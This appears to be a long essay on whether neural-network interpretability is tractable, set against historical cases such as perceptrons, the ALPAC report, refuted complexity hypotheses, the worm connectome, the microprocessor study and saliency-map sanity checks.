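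One possibility was that single neurons hardly matter and only large groups do. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations at each step, the model's loss rose by 2.9%, which they call a modest effect. On the illustrative curve used earlier to convert SAE losses into training computation, a 2.9% rise takes the loss from 2.0 to 2.058, the level of a model trained with about 31% of the computation. So the strong activations account for most of the model's performance, but the weak ones also contribute.

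Another possibility was that each neuron responds to too many things to be described briefly. The researchers traced which earlier neurons drove each activation and which later ones used it, then grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest, but some were genuinely polysemantic.

Finally, the researchers tested whether the descriptions were specific enough to predict what a neuron does. AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote the descriptions, which a judge model used to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage. The judge was 95% accurate when the alternative was random text, but this test is fairly easy because random text seldom resembles the description. A harder test was to predict how strongly a neuron fires on each token. When the researchers switched off a neuron and substituted the predicted values, they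 undid 73% of the damage that could be undone, in the range where the neuron fires strongly. The agents could also write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which is good evidence that the descriptions capture something real.

Earlier studies had reported similar findings. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed that neurons give as sparse a description as SAEs do, and used neurons to trace circuits. Shone and Dunlap, working in an Anthropic fellowship programme, looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. Their "John" neuron is active in a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The inputs look unrelated, but the neuron contributes the same word to both. In the cases they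 sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is encouraging partly because the work was done outside Goodfire.

### Twenty-three other models

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The test measures how many neurons a model must keep on each token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%.

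Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so it needs about 20 times as many. The number needed rose with model size in all four families of dense models, which have no router and use the whole network for every token.

| Model family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
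|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

Both trends are real, and which one matters depends on the purpose. A falling share suggests that a larger model uses its neurons more selectively. For explaining a particular output, the number matters. At one description per second, reading the descriptions of the 286,000 neurons behind a single Gemma 3 token would take more than three days. AI agents could read them much faster, which is part of Cammarata's plan, but somebody still has to turn the result into an explanation.

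inneratom-ai also found that the original setting was favourable. Tigges and colleagues kept 7.8% of the neurons in the chosen experts but left alone a shared expert that is always on. Counting that expert, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together brings the requirement down to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted similar tokens together. The researchers haven't run that check on Goodfire's model, where routing depends less on which token it is. Nor does the sparsity test address whether 90% of poles have one main job, and they plan a labelling study for that.

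### If superposition isn't in the neurons, is it gone?

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks that something like superposition exists in language models, but expects this compression in the residual stream and not in the neurons. The residual stream is the running list of numbers that carries information through the model, and each layer reads from it and adds to it.

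Her argument is partly that the residual stream has less space than the neurons. In an invented example, a model has 60 layers of 20,000 neurons each and a residual stream of 5,000 numbers. All 1.2 million neurons have to communicate through those 5,000 numbers, so the pressure to overlap is much greater in the stream than in the neurons. She also argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that correcting the errors probably wouldn't be worthwhile. Finally, a Goodfire method for splitting a model's weights into components found fewer active components in the neuron layers than there are neurons, whereas one would expect more if the neurons were in superposition.

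If she is right, researchers could read the neurons and still be misled about how they connect. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) examines this difficulty. Components pass information through a narrow stream, so two unrelated components can end up with a large weight between them. Such a weight looks like part of a mechanism but is useless or even harmful to the model, and labelling the components perfectly wouldn't remove it. Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer model in which they could score each connection by how much it affects the output and whether it helps.

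### From readable neurons to a readable model

Cammarata's essay drew extravagant praise, and one researcher called it a major moment in scientific history. In *Media Monitor*'s summary, the critics quoted by MIT Technology Review mostly questioned how much would follow from it. Chris Potts of Stanford, who had defended interpretability against sceptics a year earlier, called the essay little more than a hunch and said it didn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's inner workings, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic idea of where the field stands. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but said it didn't significantly change his view of the big picture.

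Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, so they don't necessarily conflict. A mechanic could correctly label 90% of an engine's parts and still not know why it stalls. Nanda's reaction makes sense for similar reasons. Someone who thought tangled neurons were the main obstacle should become much more hopeful if neurons turn out to be readable. But Nanda's team at DeepMind was already worried about a long tail of messy rules of thumb, which a network could build out of readable neurons. Potts is right that the essay is informal, though "hunch" seems too dismissive now that the companion paper has tested some of the essay's claims. Cammarata himself has said that some people took the claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

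The doubt is whether descriptions of individual neurons together explain the whole model, so labeling more neurons won't settle it. A better test would be to replace the activations of many neurons at once with values predicted from their descriptions, and measure how much the model's loss rises. Errors that hardly matter for one neuron might ruin the result when 100,000 are replaced. If the loss stayed low, including in larger models, the case for whole-model understanding would be much stronger.

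The choice of test texts matters too. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) suggests trying Goodfire's methods on patterns that a model has to learn within the prompt, gibberish, jailbreaks and the odd strings that make models malfunction. Safety researchers care most about behaviour nobody has seen before, and a description that works on ordinary text may fail in those cases. The post also proposes judging an explanation by whether it predicts the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does.

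## What happened when fields judged a problem hopeless?

If Cammarata is right, interpretability researchers gave up on reading neurons partly because of one memorable neuron and one circuit. Other fields have dropped approaches on about as little evidence. Medicine did this with the bacterial theory of ulcers. Fields have also judged problems hopeless and been right, but people retell those cases less often, so a list of famous mistakes makes pessimists seem wrong more often than they are.

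### What a perceptron can't compute

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, an early learning machine, in the late 1950s. In its simplest form it multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the total is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. It learns by adjusting the weights after mistakes. In the 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT worked out mathematically what such machines can and can't do.

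The example everyone remembers is exclusive or (XOR), which should give 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. With weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and threshold *t*, the machine has to meet four conditions:

- both inputs off, output 0: 0 ≤ *t*
- only the first on, output 1: *w*₁ > *t*
- only the second on, output 1: *w*₂ > *t*
- both on, output 0: *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ *t*

Adding the second and third conditions gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2*t*. Since *t* isn't negative, 2*t* is at least *t*, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ > *t*, which contradicts the fourth condition. No weights satisfy all the conditions, so training can't find them.

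XOR is the smallest case of parity, the question of whether an odd number of inputs are on. Minsky and Papert's main results concern a stronger machine, which computes a weighted sum of the outputs of fixed detectors, each of which takes some of an image's pixels as input. They proved that such a machine can compute parity only if at least one detector takes all the pixels as input. To tell whether a shape is in one piece, the machine needs detectors that take in more pixels as the image grows.

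These theorems are correct, but a network with a middle layer can compute XOR. One middle unit fires when *x*₁ + *x*₂ > 0.5, another fires when *x*₁ + *x*₂ > 1.5, and the output unit fires when the first is on and the second is off. Researchers knew this in 1969, but they didn't have a good way to train the middle layer because they couldn't tell which of its weights had caused a mistake. Minsky and Papert wrote that extending perceptrons to many layers would probably be "sterile", but they called this an intuitive judgement and said that confirming or rejecting it was an important research problem.

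A much simpler version spread, which the sociologist Mikel Olazaran (1996) calls the official interpretation: Minsky and Papert had shown that progress in neural networks was impossible, so researchers had to abandon the approach. Olazaran argues that this interpretation won because symbolic AI, which builds programs out of explicit symbols and rules, was establishing itself at the time, with its own funding and authorities. Funding was already uneven. According to Kube-Dojo's *The Perceptron's Fall*, Olazaran quotes an official at the Office of Naval Research, which funded Rosenblatt, on how much more the defence agency ARPA gave to symbolic AI.

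The researchers disagreed a good deal about what the proofs implied. Olazaran separates their discussions from the official history, a distinction that Triple Ampersand (2020) also credits to the sociologist Trevor Pinch. Neural networks revived in the late 1980s, helped by back-propagation, a training method that calculates how much each weight in every layer contributed to an error. People then rewrote the official history, although the theorems hadn't changed.

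It is harder to say how much the closure delayed progress. Rosenblatt died in 1971, and computers of that decade could have trained only tiny networks, so multilayer networks might have disappointed their supporters for years anyway. A funder in 1969 who thought the approach unlikely to produce much by 1975 could well have been right, but that judgment about timing differs from the claim people attributed to the proofs.

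### Machine translation in 1966

In 1964, after funding machine translation research for about a decade, the American government asked a committee led by John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories for advice. The committee, ALPAC, published its report, *Language and Machines*, in 1966. The report is mostly about costs, quality and demand, and contains no proof that machine translation is impossible.

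ALPAC accepted two reasons for supporting such research: it was intellectually challenging and broadly relevant to an agency's mission, or it clearly promised early savings, better performance or a way to meet an operational need. Most of the work had received funding for the second reason, so the committee judged it on that basis. It found little unmet demand for translation. The employment service in Washington had about 500 translators on its rolls and no requests for a full-time translator. Most physics papers were already in English, and studies suggested that scientists could learn to read Russian papers in their own field in 200 hours or less.

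John Carroll, a psychologist on the committee, had people rate sentences from human and machine translations for how intelligible they were and how much of the original they conveyed. The machine translations did worse. At a Georgetown University project, people had to correct machine output by hand to make it usable, which took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary translation. The committee concluded that useful machine translation was not in sight. It recommended funding computational linguistics as a science, and practical improvements to human translation, including machine aids.

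ALPAC didn't recommend giving up on computers and language, but a letter of July 1966, printed at the front of its report, mentions a fear that the report, read on its own, might end support for computational linguistics too. The letter passes on Pierce's proposal to spend $2.5 to $3 million a year on that research, divided among four or five centres. Pierce wanted large projects because small experiments and miniature models of language had "proved seriously deceptive in the past".

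The report confirmed a decline in funding for machine translation that had already begun. Nelson (1967), writing in *Science* soon after it came out, said that the sponsoring agencies had been growing more pessimistic, and cutting their spending, for four or five years. People usually treat the report as the cause of the collapse in funding, and Hutchins (1996), a historian of machine translation, observes that they know its reputation better than its contents. After the report, substantial American funding stopped for some twenty years, according to Pangeanic, a translation company, and the public concluded that machine translation was hopeless.

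ALPAC was right that the translations were poor, that the methods of the time wouldn't soon fix them, that aids for human translators were worth building, and that the field needed basic research. But its view of demand was too narrow. The blog post *The AI Winter, ALPAC, and an Interesting History* points out that the committee concentrated on government agencies and overlooked commerce and industry. By the late 1970s a Canadian system was translating weather forecasts every day, which was possible because forecasts use few words and constructions.

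General machine translation improved much later, first with statistical methods that learned from large collections of existing translations, and then in the 2010s with neural networks, which many AI researchers had abandoned after 1969. ALPAC's verdict has held up well if it is read as a claim that the methods of the time wouldn't produce useful translations soon. A popular summary of the report, that machines can't translate, turned out to be false.

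### Hardness beliefs that fell in October 2026

Theoretical computer science seems to offer more careful pessimism, because researchers there state exactly what they think is impossible. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of *n* numbers sum to zero, and the textbook method takes about *n*² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths (APSP) problem is to find the shortest distance between every two points in a network of *n* points, and the textbook method takes about *n*³ steps. For decades nobody could lower either exponent, so researchers hypothesized that nobody ever would, and used this to explain why faster methods for many other problems were also hard to find.

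Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) refuted the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, using an algorithm that Anthropic's model Claude discovered. The running-time exponent falls from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for APSP.

The old evidence included many reductions, which are proofs that a fast method for one problem would give a fast method for another. Researchers had reduced 3SUM and APSP to the problem of finding which edges of a sparse graph lie in triangles, and took this as a sign that the triangle problem was hard. Claude found a faster method for a version of the triangle problem in which one group of points is much smaller than the others. Slightly modified, the old reductions then turned this method into faster methods for 3SUM, APSP and many other problems.

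Researchers already had most of what they needed for the algorithm. It modifies a 1982 method for multiplying long, thin matrices, built on an identity published in 1981, to skip work that only affects unwanted entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had themselves tried similar approaches with other identities, without success. Those failures could reasonably have made an observer more pessimistic about the whole idea, but the problem was the choice of identity. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) followed within the month.

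There were also proofs that 3SUM needs about *n*² steps and APSP about *n*³, but only for restricted kinds of algorithm, such as those that only compare simple sums of a few inputs. The new method isn't one of those kinds, since it counts triangles by multiplying matrices of integers. Lipton (2014) had already discussed a reason for doubt, a result that 3SUM needs only about *n*^1.5 comparisons if the work of choosing them isn't counted. That didn't give a faster algorithm, but it showed that one apparent barrier depended on what people counted. The belief that 3SUM is hard persisted, and a paper titled *3SUM Is Really Hard* was on the 2026 list for FOCS, a leading theory conference.

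Some researchers had preferred a safer assumption, that at least one of three hypotheses was true: the 3SUM hypothesis, the APSP hypothesis, or the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (that certain logic puzzles require nearly exhaustive search). They thought it very unlikely that three separate communities of specialists had all missed something. By the end of October, AI models had refuted all three hypotheses. The communities' failures were presumably less independent than they looked, because people with similar training had tried similar tools.

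Mathematicians have twice been wrong about how fast multiplication can be. They once believed that the school method, which takes about *n*² steps for two *n*-digit numbers, was essentially the best possible, until Anatoly Karatsuba, then 23, found a faster one in 1960, as Scientific American recounts. In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen conjectured that *n* log *n* steps were enough. Harvey and van der Hoeven confirmed this in *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)* (2021), and most people in the field thought the question was settled. A news article about an early version of their work was titled *Multiplication hits the speed limit* (2019). But nobody had proved that *n* log *n* was a limit, and in October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated algorithm that beats it by a factor of (log *n*)^ε, where ε is 2^−182.

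One way to gauge these savings is to assume the old and new methods have equal overheads and work out how large the input must be before the new one halves the number of steps.

| Problem | Old bound | New bound | Input size at which the steps halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3SUM | *n*² | *n*^1.9992 | 2^1,250 numbers |
| APSP | *n*³ | *n*^2.9995 | 2^2,000 points |
| Multiplication | *n* log *n* | *n* (log *n*)^(1 − 2^−182) | 2^(2^(2^182)) digits |

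A hypothesis about a problem's difficulty can be false while the problem stays just as hard for anyone who has to solve it. For a billion numbers, the new exponent for 3SUM would save less than 2% of the steps if overheads were equal, and they are far from equal, since Alman and Vassilevska Williams call the hidden constants "enormous". In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider found that the algorithm that refuted the exponential time hypotheses is still an exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. The observable universe has about 2^266 atoms. Vitalik Buterin writes in *What AI math is like* (2026) that most, though not all, of the recent AI-discovered algorithms are similarly useless at practical sizes.

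Theorists care about the results for a different reason, the size of the saving. Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, calls the saving in multiplication enormous, however small ε is. Martin Fürer's 2007 improvement saved less than a factor of log log *n*, which eventually grows more slowly than any fixed power of log *n*, and the later steps to *n* log *n* saved far less. The new algorithm also shows that the supposed barrier wasn't there, so others can look for better algorithms.

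A problem's reputation for being hard can perpetuate itself. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* that experts and students may spend less time on a problem once people call it hard. That proof, of a conjecture about covering a network with loops, was short and mostly combined methods people had already tried. OpenAI's prompt had told the model to spend at least eight hours before considering giving up. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard says that people's belief in a different conjecture, which an AI model disproved, probably limited their progress because few of them looked for a counterexample. Fifty years without a solution is therefore weaker evidence of difficulty than it seems, unless we know how hard people were trying in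 the later decades.

### Pessimists who were right

The same batch of results vindicated some pessimists. In 2002 Subhash Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns large systems of simple equations. Khot conjectured that when some assignment of values satisfies 99% of the equations, finding one that satisfies even 1% is NP-hard, meaning that an efficient method for it would give efficient methods for a vast range of other problems. If the conjecture is true, the approximate methods already known for many optimisation problems are the best possible. One such problem is splitting a network into two groups with as many links between them as possible, where a known method always gets within about 12% of the best split.

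Aaronson (2026) recalls in *The Mathocalypse* that many complexity theorists doubted the conjecture. In October, OpenAI released a proof of it, along with a computer-checked version. If P ≠ NP, people who had stopped looking for better approximations to these problems were right to stop. Nobody has proved that P ≠ NP, and experts disagree about how soon anyone will.

Optimists may have been wrong too. For over fifty years, many researchers conjectured that two *n* × *n* matrices could be multiplied in close to *n*² steps, hardly more than it takes to write down the answer. In November, OpenAI claimed to have proved that the true exponent is 9/4, as described in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026).

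The October release also has a count of failures, which stories about mistaken pessimists nearly always lack. Aaronson reports that OpenAI tried its model on about 4,000 open problems and solved roughly a tenth of them, in a single attempt of about three hours each. That tenth isn't the rate at which verdicts of hopelessness turn out to be wrong, because the solved problems include conjectures that everyone believed, and some of the unsolved ones will presumably be solved on a second attempt. The result does suggest that a problem's long resistance was still some evidence that it would be hard, even for a very strong solver.

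### What does the attribution theorem rule out?

Interpretability has impossibility theorems too. Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved the best-known one in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022). Feature attribution gives each of a model's input variables, such as a loan applicant's income, a number for how much it contributed to a particular output. "Feature" here means one of these inputs, not something the model represents internally.

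The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. Completeness means that the attributions φ₁, φ₂, … for an input *x* add up to the difference between the model's output there and its average output over some reference population:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … = *f*(*x*) − average of *f*

Linearity means, roughly, that if one model is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the most popular methods, have both properties. The theorem also assumes that the models can be complicated enough, as neural networks easily are, that their behaviour near one input needn't determine their behaviour further away.

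Suppose two models score loan applicants by income alone, and both give 0.6 to someone earning €50,000. Near that income, the score rises with income in model A and falls in model B. Suppose also that both models have an average score of 0.4, with their scores at other incomes differing as needed. Completeness then requires an attribution of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 in both cases, so an applicant can't use it to learn whether a slightly higher income would help.

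The full theorem extends this to many inputs. For any attribution to one input, and any pattern of behaviour close to *x* that depends on that input, some model behaves that way and gets that attribution from every complete and linear method. So a test that uses only the attribution to tell two such patterns apart can do no better than random guessing. This is a stronger result than that summaries leave things out, because the attribution can leave out exactly what the user wanted to know.

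The theorem doesn't apply to methods that aren't complete and linear. The model's slope at *x*, for example, isn't complete, and it immediately distinguishes model A from model B. The applicant could also run the model again with a slightly higher income, and Bilodeau and colleagues recommend something close to this. They argue that once people specify exactly what they want to find out, evaluating the model repeatedly can work better than elaborate attribution methods. The theorem also shows only that misleading models exist. How often a trained network looks like model A but behaves like model B is an empirical question.

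*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) uses different assumptions to prove that attribution to single inputs can fail even for very simple functions if some of the inputs are correlated. It also shows that methods that score groups of inputs together can avoid this limit.

Probes, SAEs and circuit tracing try to describe what happens inside a model, so a theorem about scores assigned to the model's inputs doesn't settle whether they can succeed. Lindsey and colleagues used intervention as well as attribution when they suppressed a model's Texas features and saw its answer change. The theorem is still a setback for anyone who hoped to infer a network's local behaviour from its SHAP scores.

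### From one method to the whole goal

Minsky and Papert's theorems, ALPAC's cost comparisons and the lower bounds for 3SUM were all sound, or nearly so, but people wrongly applied them to every possible way of reaching the goal. This mistake is easy to make when a field has only one serious method, because nobody can point to another that will escape the limit. Some limits are stated together with their scope. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) explains that OpenAI's November proof, which shows that a Fourier transform takes about *n* × √(log *n*) operations, is explicitly about linear circuits, which compute only weighted sums of earlier values. A machine that can perform other operations might still be faster.

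Some objections to interpretability would apply even to methods nobody has invented yet. Google DeepMind's experiments with SAEs are good evidence, but only about the kinds of SAEs people have trained. The worry that a huge model won't compress into an explanation people can grasp would apply to any method, so it is a much more serious objection to ambitious interpretability. But nobody has proved it, and whether it holds depends on how much detail an explanation has to include.

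A goal may still be intractable even if a pessimist overstated the case against it. Back-propagation became popular 17 years after *Perceptrons*, and good general translation arrived about fifty years after the ALPAC report. DeepMind's team wants results within ten years, and a funder with that deadline could accept that a better method probably exists and still decline to pay for the search. AI may shorten such delays, as it did for mathematical problems that had been open for half a century. But mathematicians could state those problems exactly, and a computer could check the answers to many of them, while interpretability researchers don't yet agree on what a complete explanation must contain.

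## What happened when fields judged a problem solved?

When researchers haven't agreed on what would count as a solution, they can announce success too early as easily as they can give up too early. The founders of artificial intelligence announced success too early in the 1950s and 1960s. More often, people finish something real, such as a complete wiring diagram, and others mistake it for the answer to a larger question.

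### Thinking machines by 1985

In a 1957 lecture, the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell said that the world already had "machines that think, that learn, and that create" (Conversable Economist, *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020). They also predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years (University at Buffalo, *Philosophy of Computer Science*). In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do" (quoted in RealClearHistory, *Computers Don't Give a Damn*, 2020). In 1967 Marvin Minsky wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

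Early AI researchers had some grounds for confidence. *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* (American Scientist, 2012) describes early programs that played checkers and chess, proved theorems in geometry and solved analogy puzzles from IQ tests. Educated people find these tasks hard, so it was natural to expect that programs would soon manage easier ones, such as recognising a cup, but those were much harder to program. A review by Open Philanthropy (2016) quotes a historian's account of another hope, that researchers would learn how people think within a few years.

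No computer was close to the chess title in 1967, and IBM's Deep Blue didn't beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, until 1997. By 1985 machines still couldn't do most human jobs. Mitchell (2023), in *How do we know how smart AI systems are?*, takes Minsky's "generation" to be about thirty years, ending in 1997, and calls his forecast clearly overoptimistic. American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* reports that in 1982 Minsky called the AI problem "one of the hardest science has ever undertaken", which more or less conceded the point.

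The goal is now much closer. AI models have settled mathematical problems that specialists had been unable to settle for decades, although machines still can't do all the physical work that people do. Simon may turn out to have been wrong only about the date, but a funder who believed his forecast in 1965 would have retired by now.

The chess forecast was the most useful of these because it named an event and a year, so anyone could see in 1967 that it had failed. Nobody can say exactly when a problem becomes "substantially solved", so two people looking at the same machine could disagree indefinitely about whether that had happened.

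### A complete map of a worm's nervous system

*C. elegans* is a nematode worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. In 1986 John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published a nearly complete map of how those neurons connect, traced from electron microscope images of very thin slices of the worm. The paper's running title was "The mind of a worm". Because the worm has so few neurons, it seemed reasonable to hope that a wiring diagram, or connectome, would let researchers work out how it decides what to do.

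The wiring diagram was accurate, but it lacked much of the information needed to predict activity. *Connectomes*, a recent review, points out that a wiring diagram doesn't show a connection's sign (whether one neuron excites or inhibits the other) or its strength. Ten connections of unknown sign are compatible with 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different circuits, even before accounting for differences in strength.

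Neurons also influence one another by routes outside the synapses. *Every route counts, but some count more* (Valverde-Albacete, 2026) models the worm's working network as a changing combination of electrical, synaptic and hormonal signals and two other kinds of chemical messenger. A fixed map also captures change poorly. Worms can learn within a minute, and *Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems (dLDS) models reveal instantaneous, context-dependent dynamic connectivity* notes that neural activity differs from worm to worm. Brenner himself later called for maps that combined anatomy with molecular and functional data, according to *CeDNe*, which describes software for combining them.

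Forty years on, researchers can predict some things from the wiring, most successfully about movement. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* reports that certain structural features robustly predict how neurons work together, particularly in the circuits for locomotion, but that the exact relationship between wiring, activity and behaviour "remains unresolved". *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* models the neurons that command the common movements. Its introduction says that relatively little is known about how the neurons between the senses and the muscles jointly make decisions.

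In *Benchmarking the Connectomes of Caenorhabditis elegans within the Reservoir Computing Framework*, Nichele (2026) used the worm's wiring as a fixed network and trained only a small output layer to do computing tasks. Networks of the same size with randomised connections often did better. Worms don't perform these tasks, so this is weak evidence about the worm, but it suggests that a model can perform well without the real wiring contributing much.

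*The digital sphinx* (Tuthill, 2026) reports connecting a worm's connectome to a simulated fly's body and training an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The simulated fly walked very much like a real one. Since worms have no legs, the realistic walking can't be evidence that the model captured how either animal works.

Work on flies suggests a better check than the sphinx's walk, which did not test the inside of the model. Researchers can compare the model's neural activity with that of living flies. 许 (2026), in *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*, a Chinese news report, describes how researchers linked a fly connectome to a simulated body with 96 leg muscles. When they prompted the simulated fly to turn, a group of neurons running from its brain to its nerve cord produced activity similar to that in living flies making similar movements. In earlier work, a model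 built from the fly's visual wiring predicted activity that matched recordings from real neurons. Popular demonstrations usually skip this comparison. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined a video of a virtual fly playing a rhythm game and found that its maker had overtrained it on one track and that it hardly used what it saw.

### Donkey Kong transistors

Researchers can't check an explanation of an animal's brain against the right answer because nobody knows it. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore applied standard neuroscience methods to a chip that engineers understand completely. They used a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. The simulation records the state of all 3,510 transistors. They treated starting up the video games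 *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* as the chip's three "behaviours".

A textbook explains such a chip as a hierarchy. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then typically moves numbers between small stores called registers or sends them to a unit that does arithmetic. These parts consist of simpler circuits, which consist of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the methods would lead someone towards this description.

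They disabled transistors one at a time, as a neuroscientist might study brain damage. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any of the other 385 stopped only one or two games, but no transistor is specialised for a game, so it would be wrong to call some of them "Donkey Kong transistors". Each does a small part of a general job, such as adding two digits, that one game needed at start-up and another didn't.

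Other methods also produced patterns that looked meaningful:

- Some transistors switched at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although they had no direct role in setting it.
- An analysis of the wiring sorted the transistors into several types, but the chip has only one physical type.
- Average activity in different regions showed rhythms much like brain waves, which were by-products of the computation.
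- A statistical test of which regions influence which got some links right, such as the registers' effect on the accumulator (the store for arithmetic results), but missed an obvious link in the other direction in *Pitfall*.
- A method for summarising all the activity at once picked out the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory.

The methods found real structure but missed the organisation that explains why the chip behaves as it does. More data wouldn't have helped, because Jonas and Kording already had all the data. Without the textbook description of the chip, they would have had trouble telling the clock signal, which is a real part of the design, from the misleading brightness patterns.

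The comparison is limited because a brain isn't a processor. Jonas and Kording also say they used the methods naively, and they think disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation instead of starting a whole game. Still, they saw little reason to expect the same methods to produce more meaningful results on a brain. Interpretability researchers also disable components and look for units that respond to particular inputs, so they could make the same mistakes, though they can choose much narrower tasks than starting a game.

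### Maps that looked right

A saliency map marks the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier's decision. If the classifier labels a photograph "bird" and the map highlights the bird, the explanation looks convincing. By 2018 such maps were a popular way to explain image classifiers, and researchers had proposed many ways to make them. People were using the maps as though they were explanations, although nobody had formally declared the problem of explaining classifiers solved.

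The simplest map is the gradient. For an input image *x* and a class score *S*, it is

*E*(*x*) = ∂*S*/∂*x*

which measures how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Many people found these maps noisy and preferred methods that gave cleaner pictures. Guided backpropagation, for instance, works backwards through the network as the gradient does but discards negative values on the way.

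In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depended on what the model had learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, until nothing learned was left. A map that explains the trained model should change a great deal under this test. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. Such a network can memorise its training images but does no better than guessing on new ones, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

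Gradient maps changed in both tests, as did maps from GradCAM, which works from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation's maps hardly changed when the researchers randomised the weights, and they still highlighted plausible parts of the image for the network trained on shuffled labels. Adebayo and colleagues found that the failing maps looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, which outlines shapes without using any model. People had seen the outline of a bird and assumed that the network was "looking at" the bird.

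Several other methods, including Integrated Gradients, gave mixed results. They roughly multiply each pixel by its gradient. A black pixel has the value 0, so the product is 0 whatever the gradient, and a white digit on a black background stays visible even when the gradients are random. The signs in such maps changed almost immediately, so correlation with the original fell to zero, but a person could still see the original shape.

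The researchers called their work a step towards better evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods", and later work justifies that caution. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modified the pixel-times-gradient method so that shapes in its maps faded when the weights were randomized. But passing the checks doesn't make a map correct. Noise computed from the weights would pass, because it would change completely whenever they did, even though it would explain nothing.

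Failing a sanity check was also less conclusive than it had seemed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that results depended on how researchers randomised the weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that they also depended on the task. When images contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted that object and passed a modified test. The original result therefore doesn't show that guided backpropagation never reflects the model, but it still shows that a plausible picture isn't enough evidence that it does.

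Researchers have kept using the test despite these limits. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended it to models that locate objects, the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) includes it among ways to evaluate saliency methods, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) ran it on a new kind of image classifier. Researchers still have no correct maps to compare with for real photographs and real networks.

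### Protein structures in 2020

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into particular three-dimensional shapes, and the shape largely determines what a protein does. Biologists have known since the 1960s that the sequence of amino acids normally determines the shape. Working out a shape in the laboratory can take years, so biologists wanted to compute it from the sequence.

Protein structure prediction also had premature claims of success. In the early 1990s, new methods seemed to be making rapid and often decisive progress, but they did badly in practical use. Some researchers had probably been "predicting" structures they already knew (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021, *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*), and knowing the answer can bias even a careful person.

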